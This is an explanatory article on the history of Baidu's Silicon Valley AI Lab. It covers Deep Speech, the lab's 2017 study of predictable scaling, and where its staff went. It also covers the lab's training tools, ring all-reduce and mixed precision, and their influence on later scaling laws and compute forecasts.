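# Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and its influence on AI scaling and forecasting

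## The lab and its experiments on data and model size

The Chinese internet search company Baidu ran its Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) in Sunnyvale, California. From 2014 the lab worked mainly on speech recognition. Its systems were neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers called parameters. In December 2017 researchers at the lab published a study of how the errors of such networks shrink as the number of examples grows. The errors followed the same simple formula in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, regularly enough to allow predictions.

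That study came out two years before OpenAI's much better-known paper on scaling laws, and it is the main reason the lab still comes up in histories of AI. The other reason is Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, who worked there in 2014 and 2015 and noticed informally that more data and bigger models kept helping. Amodei had left well before 2017, and other people made the study's measurements, though popular accounts tend to conflate his observations with the study.

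### Founding and decline

Baidu (2014) announced the lab on 16 May 2014, when it opened its research centre in Sunnyvale, and named Andrew Ng as Baidu's chief scientist the same day. Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, had founded Google's team for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At Baidu he led the Californian lab and two labs in Beijing. Adam Coates, a researcher from his Stanford group, ran the Californian lab day to day. *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) reported that Baidu planned to invest $300 million over five years in the lab and a development office. Ng hoped to have 70 researchers and engineers by the end of 2015. Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), puts Ng's budget at $100 million. The figures may differ because the larger one includes the development office.

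Ng and Coates told MIT Technology Review that their long-term goal was software that could learn without labelled examples. The lab's best-known work instead used increasingly large sets of labelled recordings. More immediately, Ng wanted to halve the time it took to train a new speech model, which was a week or more. One of the first hires was Bryan Catanzaro from Nvidia, which made the graphics processors (GPUs) on which the lab trained its networks. By September 2015, Ng told Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that much of the progress in machine learning came from more computing power and more data. He compared computing power to a rocket's engine and data to its fuel, and admitted that academics disliked the idea.

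Ng resigned on 22 March 2017. In his farewell post, reprinted in full in Crowe's *Baidu AI Leader Andrew Ng Resigns* (2017), he wrote that Baidu's AI group had roughly 1,300 people, 300 of them in its research arm. Coates had left by September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017).

Accounts differ on when the lab broke up. 成 (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a bitter contest between Ng's researchers and Baidu's speech engineers in Beijing, and says that Baidu folded the lab into its autonomous driving division and other units a few months after Ng left. Kantrowitz also blames turf battles and an exodus of staff, but places the collapse around OpenAI's founding in 2015. Both dates are hard to reconcile with documents from the time. Hersey (2018) still listed the lab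 as one of Baidu's existing research labs in January 2018. Joel Hestness, first author of the scaling study, still spoke as a member of the lab at a San Francisco conference on 7 September 2018 (Hestness (2018), in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*). The lab probably lost its staff and independence gradually, while its name stayed in use. In any case, the scaling study appeared after both of the lab's original leaders had left.

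### Deep Speech and Deep Speech 2

A conventional speech recogniser in 2014 was a chain of separate parts. Engineers designed the audio features by hand, built a model of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), added a dictionary that spelled out words in phonemes, and tuned each part for accents and noise. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of this with one network, which took in a spectrogram, a record of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and output a probability for each letter of the alphabet. Such a system is called "end-to-end" because the network learns the whole path from sound to letters, without being given phonemes. A separate language model then corrected misspellings such as "bostin" for "Boston".

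The team kept the network simple so that they could train it on far more speech. It had five layers, only one of them recurrent (able to carry information from one moment of the recording to another), because recurrent layers are the hardest to spread over several GPUs. The team collected 5,000 hours of read speech from 9,600 speakers and added public recordings to reach more than 7,000 hours. They also remixed the speech with background noise on each pass through the data, so the network trained on over 100,000 hours of distinct audio.

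Deep Speech reached a word error rate of 16.0% on Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversations, against 18.4% for the best earlier published result. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. In noise, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, against 30.5% for Google's product, the best of four commercial products tested. The noise comparison is weak evidence because it uses only 82 short clips from a test set that the team recorded itself, and it leaves out every clip for which any of the products returned nothing.

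A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) took the same approach much further. The best English model had 11 layers and was trained on 11,940 hours of speech, 8,600 of them from Baidu's own collections. A Mandarin version, which wrote Chinese characters directly, was trained on 9,400 hours. The paper also gave the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One training run took tens of exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), which would have taken a single GPU three to six weeks. With 16 GPUs, the lab's software sustained about 50 trillion operations a second and finished in three to five days, which comes to between 1.3 and 2.2 × 10^19 operations.

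Faster training made it practical to ask what the extra data was buying. The team drew random subsets of the English recordings, trained a network of 68 million parameters on each, and measured word error on two sets of held-out speech:

| Hours of training speech | Word error, regular speech (%) | Word error, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
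| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. On axes where each step multiplies by ten, a power law plots as a straight line, and every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same fraction, which they put at about 40%. The table only partly supports this. Error on regular speech falls by 53% from 120 to 1,200 hours and by 39% from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, so the line bends. One plausible reason is that the model stayed the same size throughout and had less spare capacity as the data grew.

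They tested size as well, this time keeping the data fixed at the full English set. The figures below are for gated recurrent networks, in which learned switches control what the network carries forward from one moment to the next:

| Parameters (millions) | Word error, regular speech (%) | Word error, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.59 | 21.38 |
| 38 | 9.06 | 17.07 |
| 70 | 8.54 | 15.98 |
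| 100 | 7.78 | 14.17 |

A network more than five times larger made about a quarter fewer errors on regular speech, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at 100 million parameters. A simpler recurrent network of that size did slightly better, with an error rate of 7.73%. The paper did not fit a formula to these results. It examined data and model size separately, and only in speech recognition, as a guide to building a better system.

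It is uncertain how much of this reached Baidu's customers. Amodei and colleagues described a Mandarin version running on production servers that answered nearly all requests within 67 milliseconds, but 成 reports that Baidu's live products mostly continued to use the Beijing team's system.

### The 2017 scaling study

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, turned the side experiment into the main one. Two of the nine authors, Sharan Narang and Gregory Diamos, had worked on Deep Speech 2. Their object was the learning curve, which in their usage is the error of a family of models plotted against the amount of training data. (Many people use the same phrase for the progress of a single model during training, which is a different thing.) They proposed that learning curves follow

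error = a × (data)^b

where a is a constant for the problem and b, the scaling exponent, is a negative number that sets how fast error falls. An exponent near zero means that extra data helps very little. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but nobody had checked across several real applications.

Their procedure was the same in each field:

1. Take a model design that recently held the best result on a large dataset, and reproduce that result.
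2. Shuffle the dataset, so that any piece of it resembles the whole, and cut it into shards that roughly double in size (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%) over two to three orders of magnitude. Set aside one validation set to score every model.
3. On the smallest shard, train many versions of the design with different numbers of layers and units, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
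4. Move to the next shard, guess how much larger the best model should be, search around that guess, and repeat up to the largest shard. In most cases, search over learning rates and batch sizes too.

Joining the best model from every shard gives a learning curve in which model size can grow with the data. When the team held a translation model at a fixed size, its error levelled off as the data outgrew it, and they had to add a constant to the formula to make it fit. When they let the model grow, the curve stayed straight for longer.

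The table lists the exponents they found. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming that error can fall to zero.

| Task | Exponent b | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | −0.128 | 8.5% | about 225 times |
| Language modelling, words | −0.066 | 4.5% | about 36,000 times |
| Language modelling, characters | −0.094 | 6.3% | about 1,600 times |
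| Image classification | −0.309 | 19% | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | about 10 times |

The last columns come from the exponents. For speech, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.299, or 0.81, a cut of about 19%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.299) times the data, or roughly ten times as much. The same calculations for a model that predicts the next word give a cut of 4.5% and a factor of about 36,000. So a speech team could reasonably plan to halve its errors by collecting more recordings, but a team working on word prediction could not do the same with any dataset foreseeable at the time.

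The table makes a real difference between speech and word models look larger than it is. The speech figure is a rate of wrong characters, while the word figure is cross-entropy, a loss that rises as the model gives less probability to the word that came next. Halving cross-entropy is a large improvement. For example, a model as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words would have to become as certain as one choosing among ten. The choice of measure alone can change the exponent substantially. With the same image networks, Hestness and colleagues got −0.309 when they counted only the network's first guess and −0.488 when they accepted a correct answer among its top five. The 36,000-fold figure is also far beyond the range anyone measured. The word models trained on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection, a 400-fold range over which the fitted line drops by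 only about a third.

Hestness and colleagues described a full learning curve as having three regions. With very little data, a model can do no better than guessing. Their image networks needed about 25 pictures of each kind of object to get past this stage. In the second region, the power-law region, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same fraction. Finally, the curve flattens at the irreducible error, which remains however much data is added, because some examples are labeled wrongly and some questions have no single right answer, as is often the case when predicting the next word of a sentence. The team saw this last region only in toy problems, so the study doesn't estimate the irreducible error for speech or text.

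The researchers were most surprised that changing a network's design barely affected the slope of its curve. In word modelling, they compared two kinds of recurrent network with quite different internals, and the curves were nearly parallel, with exponents of −0.066 and −0.070. Doubling the number of layers in one of them made it about 1.5% less accurate but didn't change the slope. In speech, Deep Speech 2 and a rival design that used attention (a mechanism for picking out the relevant part of the recording) had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, lowered the character models' error curve by about 5%, again with almost no change in slope. This evidence suggests that a better design reduces error by the same percentage at every scale. If that is right, researchers can compare designs on small datasets and scale up only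 the best one. However, the researchers warned that a badly tuned model can do no better than guessing even with plenty of data, which would make a small test misleading.

The claim about design rests on only a few comparisons in language and speech, because translation and image classification each had a single family of networks. All the models were recurrent or convolutional (built from small filters that slide across an image or a sound). None was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google had introduced earlier in 2017.

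The study also found that the number of parameters in the best-fitting model grew as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below one, so models needed to grow more slowly than their datasets. The exponent was about 0.69 for the main word models, so ten times the data called for about five times the parameters. It was 0.57 for image networks and ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for character models, depending on the optimiser. If the computation per example grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one pass over ten times as many words with a model five times as large takes about 50 times the computation.

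Computing power limited the experiments. The paper's data took roughly 50 years of GPU time to produce. The longest runs lasted six weeks, and the largest models on the largest shards often did not fit in a GPU's memory. Results also began to drift above the trend line at the largest sizes, starting at about 10% of the billion-word collection for word models and about 2% for character models. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to tuning, since larger models are harder to optimise, and they closed much of the gap by searching harder for good batch sizes and learning rates.

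They may well have been right, but if a point on the line counts as a success and a point above it counts as a reason to keep tuning, the search is biased towards finding power laws. The paper sensibly recommends this approach for debugging, but it is a weaker test of whether the line continues, because the deviations came exactly where the next order of magnitude would begin. The translation exponent of −0.128 is the least certain of the set for a related reason, which is that the paper describes it as the result of projecting the curve forward.

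The paper's plots all have the amount of data on the horizontal axis, and none shows error against training compute. But Hestness and colleagues pointed out that anyone with the curves for error and model size against data could work out how much computation a given accuracy would require, and they recommended this to hardware designers as a way to forecast demand.

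## How its staff and training tools reached other AI companies

By the time the scaling study came out, Amodei and several other members of the speech team had left Baidu. They took what they had learned to OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The lab had also given away some of its training software. The spread of the software is easier to trace than the spread of ideas, for which the main evidence is what people remember.

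### Amodei's route from Baidu to Anthropic

Amodei joined the lab in November 2014 with a background in physics and biology but none in machine learning. Greg Diamos, an early member of the lab, told Kantrowitz that the team did not know what to make of his application. Diamos urged the others to hire Amodei because of some code he had read that Amodei wrote at Stanford.

Amodei gave his fullest account of what came next in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. As a newcomer, he looked at the lab's speech networks and wondered what would happen if he added layers, data and training time, which he treated as "independent dials". Increasing each one helped. He said that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the pattern. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), he attributed noticing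 it to "beginner's luck" and to his assignment. Baidu wanted the best possible speech recogniser and supplied plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a young academic, he said, has to come up with something that looks clever. At first he assumed that the pattern held only for speech.

He is a little too modest about the measuring, given the figures in the Deep Speech 2 paper, but those figures are less smooth than the "very smooth trends" he described to Kantrowitz.

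Amodei considered joining OpenAI when it was founded, but instead spent ten months at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, before moving to OpenAI in 2016. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei told Patel that the remark persuaded him the pattern was general. He later saw it again in OpenAI's work on robotics and the video game Dota.

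In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described in 2026 in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had argued that clever techniques matter much less than a short list of inputs: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, training time, and an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale. The last two of the seven items concerned numerical stability, which means keeping values from growing out of control or shrinking to almost nothing as they pass through the network. Amodei said he still held the hypothesis and now also applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. He said that performance there also rises steadily with the logarithm of training time.

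At OpenAI, Amodei could act on this. According to Kantrowitz, the company put him in charge of the language model GPT-3 and gave the project 50–60% of its computing power. GPT-3 was about 100 times the scale of its predecessor and cost tens of millions of dollars. In December 2020 he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), the investor Anjney Midha recalls offering to find $500,000 for the new company, then learning that Amodei meant $500 million.

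The speech networks may not have led directly to that sum. The evidence for the link is his own recollection, years after the event, and his company depends on scaling continuing to work. His accounts also differ on when he became convinced. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it "clicked" in 2017, when early results from OpenAI's first GPT model made language look like the right place to scale. In the conversation with Midha, he said the decisive moment was GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 he told Patel that he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" and gave it even odds at the time. His confidence probably grew over about five years, from a hunch he formed at Baidu to a belief based mostly on evidence he saw at OpenAI.

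He also grants that Sutskever may have held the view first, and that a few other people reached it at about the same time. Google researchers invented the transformer and Alec Radford built the first GPT, so OpenAI would probably have trained large language models without anyone from Baidu. It is plausible that Amodei's experience at Baidu made OpenAI willing to spend so much on GPT-3 so early, but his testimony isn't enough to establish it.

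Retellings tend to omit these qualifications. *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that the improvement Amodei noticed at Baidu was as predictable as a law of physics, and that he staked everything on it more than a decade ago. Amodei's own account supports neither claim, since he described an informal impression that he thought might apply only to speech. Diamos, who stayed at Baidu and co-authored the 2017 study, had firmer grounds for enthusiasm. He told Kantrowitz that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life".

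### Where his colleagues went

For the rest of the staff, author lists are more reliable than people's memories. Everyone listed below published with the Baidu lab and later worked on large models elsewhere.

| Person | Work at Baidu | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Rewon Child | Speech recognition | OpenAI: GPT-2 and the 2020 scaling paper |
| Heewoo Jun | Deep Speech 2; 2017 scaling study | OpenAI: a late-2020 paper extending scaling laws to images, video and mathematics |
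| Erich Elsen | Deep Speech; Deep Speech 2 | DeepMind: Chinchilla, a 2022 study of the best model size for a given training compute |
| Sharan Narang | Deep Speech 2; 2017 scaling study | Google: the language model PaLM; then Meta: Llama 2 |
| Bryan Catanzaro | Deep Speech; Deep Speech 2 | Nvidia: Megatron-LM, software for splitting a language model across many GPUs |
| Mostofa Patwary | 2017 scaling study | Nvidia: Megatron-LM |
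| Joel Hestness | 2017 scaling study | Cerebras, a chip maker: the Cerebras-GPT language models |

The strongest link is to Nvidia. The 2019 Megatron-LM paper has six authors, five of whom had published with the Baidu lab, so the project looks much like the lab's old systems team at a new employer. The links to the best-known scaling papers are weaker. OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper has ten authors, two of whom, Amodei and Child, came from Baidu. The Chinchilla paper has 22, including Elsen, who also came from Baidu. A shared author means that someone on the project knew the lab's methods, but the idea for the project may have come from elsewhere.

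### Ring all-reduce

In February 2017 the lab released the code it used to train one network on many GPUs. In this method, called data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the network and uses a different slice of the examples to compute gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. At every training step, the GPUs have to average their gradients before updating their copies of the network.

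The obvious method is to send all the gradients to one GPU, which averages them and sends the result back. In the post that accompanied the code, Baidu Research calculated how long this would take for a speech network with 300 million parameters. At four bytes each, the gradients take up 1.2 gigabytes. Over a network that carries one gigabyte a second, the exchange adds 1.2 seconds to every training step with two GPUs and 10.8 seconds with ten. The delay grows with every GPU added because all the others must exchange data with the same one.

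A ring all-reduce avoids the queue. ("All-reduce" is the general name for an operation that combines numbers from many processors and gives every processor the result.) The GPUs form a circle, and each one sends data only to its neighbour on one side and receives only from its neighbour on the other. With N GPUs:

1. Each GPU cuts its list of gradients into N chunks.
2. For N−1 steps, each GPU passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds the incoming numbers to its own copy of that chunk. Every GPU then holds the finished total for one chunk.
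3. For another N−1 steps, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the circle, and each incoming chunk overwrites the old one.

Suppose three GPUs hold three numbers each and need the totals. A sends to B, B to C, and C to A:

| After step | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| 1 | 1, 2, **303** | **11**, 20, 30 | 100, **220**, 300 |
| 2 | 1, **222**, 303 | 11, 20, **333** | **111**, 220, 300 |
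| 3 | **111**, 222, 303 | 11, **222**, 333 | 111, 220, **333** |
| 4 | 111, 222, **333** | **111**, 222, 333 | 111, **222**, 333 |

Bold marks the number that each GPU has just updated. Every link in the circle is busy at every step, and each GPU sends four numbers in all. In general, if the full list holds K numbers and the ring has N GPUs, each GPU sends 2(N−1) chunks of K/N numbers, for a total of 2K(N−1)/N. This total is less than 2K for any N. For the 1.2-gigabyte example, each GPU sends 1.2 gigabytes in a ring of two, 2.16 in a ring of ten and 2.34 in a ring of 40.

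The lab saved more time by overlapping the exchange with the calculation. The gradients of a network's last layer are computed first, so the GPUs can start averaging those while they work on the earlier layers. In Baidu Research's test, a training step for a language model took about 370 milliseconds on one GPU and 650 to 700 on 40. In its post, Baidu Research called the scaling linear. Throughput did rise at a steady rate as GPUs were added, but the times imply that 40 GPUs did about 22 times the work of one.

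Little of this was new to people who worked with supercomputers. Baidu Research's post called the ring "well-known" in that field, though a line added later says that Baidu "pioneered" the technique. The post cited a 2009 paper by Pitch Patarasuk and Xin Yuan, which showed that the ring makes the best possible use of a network's capacity when messages are large. By 2011, machine-learning researchers had used another form of all-reduce to train simpler models on about a thousand machines. Nvidia had already presented NCCL, its own library for communication between GPUs, in 2015. Baidu's release was not the largest demonstration even in 2017. *Baidu Targets Deep Learning Scalability Challenges* (Hemsoth Prickett, 2017), an article for The Next Platform, reported that the open version reached 40 GPUs with Google's TensorFlow software, while a university team had reached 180 with a different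 package.

Baidu gave people who built neural networks a clear explanation of the method and working code. It described its library as a template for others to copy, and engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber soon did. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) report in *Horovod* that TensorFlow's standard method wasted about half of Uber's computing power on 128 GPUs. The engineers turned Baidu's draft code into a separate package, Horovod, which users could add to their programs with a few extra lines. They also merged small messages into larger ones, because the ring method handles tiny messages badly. On two standard image networks, Horovod used 88% of the hardware's ideal capacity and ran about twice as fast as before.

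The paper also shows that Uber had already replaced Baidu's ring code with the faster version in Nvidia's NCCL. Uber's *Horovod Joins the LF Deep Learning Foundation as its Newest Project* dates Horovod's public release to October 2017, eight months after Baidu released its code. Later users included Amazon, Alibaba and Nvidia, according to LF AI & Data's *Horovod Home*. Horovod has since been superseded. Its last new version came out in June 2023, and the Linux Foundation's *Horovod* page now marks the project as archived.

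The ring is still in use. In *Demystifying NCCL*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat it as one of NCCL's two main methods for all-reduce. The other is a tree, in which totals travel up through branches and back down. The ring's weakness is that it takes many steps, each of which adds a small delay. According to formulas in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025), a ring across 128 machines of eight GPUs each incurs 2,046 delays between machines, while a tree incurs 14, plus 14 shorter ones inside the machines. These delays take up most of the time for small messages, so the tree tends to be faster. The ring can still be faster for large messages, as it was in tests by *SpCCL* (2026) on messages of roughly 50 and 500 megabytes.

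The largest training runs have moved further from Baidu's setup. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Meta built for its Llama 4 models, which extends NCCL and replaces parts of it. The system shortened training steps by up to 12%. Meta still uses all-reduce, but models of this size do not fit on one GPU, so engineers also split the parameters among GPUs. They then often run the two halves of the all-reduce separately, one to add up gradients and the other to gather parameters when a layer needs them.

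### Mixed-precision training

The lab's other lasting tool, mixed-precision training, came from a collaboration with Nvidia. In 2017, neural networks normally stored each number in 32 bits. Using 16 bits saves memory and lets suitable chips calculate faster, but 16-bit numbers are less precise and cover a narrower range, and many networks trained badly with them. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) showed how to use 16 bits for most of the work without losing accuracy. Paulius Micikevicius of Nvidia was its first author, and Narang, Diamos and Elsen were among the other ten.

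One problem is that small updates can be lost to rounding. Near the value 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. If an update adds 0.0001 to a parameter with the value 1, the sum rounds back to 1, and the same happens at every later step. The solution is to keep a 32-bit "master" copy of every parameter. The network calculates with 16-bit copies, but updates are added to the master copy, where ten additions of 0.0001 add up to 0.001. In one of the paper's tests, updating the 16-bit parameters directly made the result 80% less accurate in relative terms. The extra copy adds relatively little memory because most of the memory holds the network's intermediate results, which stay at 16 bits. Total memory use still falls by about half.

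Gradients can also be too small for the format. The smallest positive 16-bit number in this format is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the network's error by a large constant, such as 1,024, before computing the gradients. This makes every gradient larger by the same factor, so that small ones don't become zero. The software then divides the gradients by 1,024 before updating the master copy. The third technique was to add up the products of 16-bit numbers in 32 bits, so that rounding errors don't accumulate in long sums.

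Choosing the constant took some care because too large a value pushes gradients past the top of the range. Software now usually adjusts the constant during training, raising it while gradients stay within the range and lowering it after an overflow. *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) proposed a separate scale for each layer.

Many developers no longer need loss scaling. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the 2017 recipe, but notes the growing use of bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers and so keeps tiny gradients. Its values are spaced even more coarsely, however, which makes the master copy more useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends loss scaling only for the older 16-bit format. It recommends 32-bit master copies for both formats, except in short fine-tuning runs, where the updates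 are large enough not to be lost to rounding.

### DeepBench and MLPerf

Baidu also wanted chip makers to build hardware that suited its networks. In 2016 it published DeepBench, a set of speed tests for the basic operations of deep learning, such as multiplying matrices and running an all-reduce. Chip designers could use the results to see which operations were slow. The tests did not measure how long a chip would take to train a useful model, because they left out everything that happens between the operations.

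MLPerf, which Baidu launched in 2018 with Google, Intel, several universities and others, measures that directly. Its training tests time how long a system takes to train a whole model to a set level of accuracy. This central measure came from a Stanford benchmark called DAWNBench, so DeepBench contributed mainly people and purpose. Diamos helped found MLPerf, and he and Micikevicius both co-wrote the paper that described it. MLPerf has replaced DeepBench as the industry's common benchmark, and chip makers were still submitting results to it in 2025.

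## From its learning curves to scaling laws and compute forecasts

In 2017 Hestness and colleagues proposed using their learning curves to forecast how much computation a target accuracy would require. They argued that each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain in accuracy. They also suggested a chip that gave up some accuracy for speed might produce more accurate results overall, because its users could train larger models on more data. Three of the nine authors did the full calculation in 2019.

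### Baidu's own projection

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, set a target for each task, using experts' opinions and earlier estimates of the irreducible error. For word prediction, they wanted to reduce the loss from 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word (a nat is a unit of cross-entropy), which is near an estimated lower limit for English. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The learning curve has an exponent of −0.066, so the data must grow by a factor of (3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066), or about 100.
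2. The best model size grows as the data to the power 0.68, so the model must be 100^0.68, or about 23, times larger.
3. The computation for each training example grows in proportion to model size, so one pass over the data takes 100 × 23, or 2,300, times as much computation.

The table gives their multiples for data and model size. The last column multiplies the two.

| Task | Error, then and target | Data | Model size | Computation per pass |
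|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | 100× | 23× | 2,300× |
| Language modelling, characters | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 971× | 456× | 440,000× |
| Translation | 28% to 12% of word pieces | 750× | 90× | 68,000× |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% to 4% of characters | 33× | 6.6× | 220× |
| Image classification | 19.4% to 5% of images | 81× | 12× | 970× |

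Baidu's researchers estimated that one pass through the training data on a single chip comparable to Nvidia's V100 would take about three months for speech or images, 84 years for words and about 9,600 years for characters. They worked out how to cut the word model's time to about a week by using a leaner network and 2,048 chips that averaged their gradients by ring all-reduce.

The projection got the scale of later models about right. Hestness and colleagues expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. They were wrong about the design, since they urged chip makers to pay more attention to recurrent networks, which transformers soon replaced in language work. Their data multiples are also sensitive to errors in the fit, because the exponents are small. If the exponent for translation were −0.15 instead of −0.128, reaching the target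 would take about 280 times as much data, not 750. The projection is also incomplete as a forecast, because it lists requirements without estimating when they would be met.

### What OpenAI added

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) cited both Baidu papers and called that work "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". It took the same basic approach as the 2017 study and agreed with Baidu that design matters less than scale. Changing the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Of the two former Baidu researchers on the paper, Rewon Child helped build the transformer code and Amodei gave guidance.

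OpenAI's models were transformers, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the team treated training compute as a separate variable. A tenfold increase in parameters cut the loss by about 16%, a tenfold increase in data by 20%, and a tenfold increase in efficiently allocated compute by 11%, provided that nothing else limited the model's performance. The compute exponent, −0.050, implies that halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. The trends covered six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute. The data range was a much smaller advance, running from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a thousandfold, compared with 400-fold for Baidu's word models.

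Baidu had one formula for error and another for model size. Kaplan and colleagues combined size and data in a single formula:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens. Nc and Dc are constants, and αN and αD are the exponents for model size and data. The second term vanishes when data is practically unlimited, so only model size matters, and the first vanishes when the model is enormous, so only data matters. To keep the penalty for limited data from growing as the model gets larger, the second term has to shrink as fast as the first, so data must grow as N^(αN/αD). The team estimated the exponent αN/αD at 0.74.

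Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A company could choose a compute budget and calculate the best model size, the amount of data and the expected loss before training a model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times the data.

### How much data a larger model needs

On one point they openly disagreed with Baidu. The 2017 study, they noted, had found "super-linear scaling of dataset size with model size", while they found that data could grow more slowly than the model. The figures for a model ten times larger look hard to reconcile:

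| Rule | What it answers | Data for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu 2017, word models | Which model size is best for a fixed dataset? | 28× |
| OpenAI 2020, overfitting | How much data stops the overfitting penalty from growing? | 5.5× |
| OpenAI 2020, compute | What is the best split of a fixed compute budget? | 2.3× |
| DeepMind 2022 (Chinchilla) | What is the best split of a fixed compute budget? | 10× |

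Baidu found that the size of the best model grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so a model ten times larger becomes the best choice when there is 10^(1/0.69), or about 28, times as much text. OpenAI's figure of 5.5 is 10^0.74, and it measures how much more data a model ten times larger needs to limit overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. A dataset can be large enough to limit overfitting and still be too small for the larger model to be the best choice.

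Even when text is plentiful, each extra training token uses compute that could have gone into a larger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests.

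So neither OpenAI's overfitting rule nor Chinchilla refutes the Baidu result. The last two rows do conflict, because they give different answers to the same question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to OpenAI's extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which favoured large models trained briefly. It gives GPT-3 one or two tokens per parameter, against Chinchilla's 20. Danny Hernandez, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) that training for longer made models three to four times more efficient.

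*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported. Their 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the cost of training, so developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

If used to decide how to allocate compute, Baidu's curves come closer to DeepMind's Chinchilla results than OpenAI's do. With ten times the compute, Baidu's curves imply training a model 2.6 times larger on 3.9 times the data, while DeepMind's results imply multiplying each by 3.2. This may be a coincidence, since the Baidu team was not trying to optimise compute.

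### Forecasts of training compute

A forecast based on compute depends on how fast training compute is growing and how much the extra compute improves performance. Baidu's curves concern the second. The best-known early measurement of the first is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez. It estimated the compute used to train 15 prominent systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

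Deep Speech 2 is one of the points on Amodei and Hernandez's chart. They estimated its training compute in two ways. Counting the network's operations gave 2.6 × 10^19, and assuming that 16 GPUs ran for five days at half their peak speed gave 2.1 × 10^19 operations, which is close to what the original paper's figures imply. Baidu's work therefore entered the forecast directly, but only as one measurement of how much compute people were using. Amodei and Hernandez also wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". That fits the Baidu study, published five months earlier, but their calculation uses none of the study's exponents.

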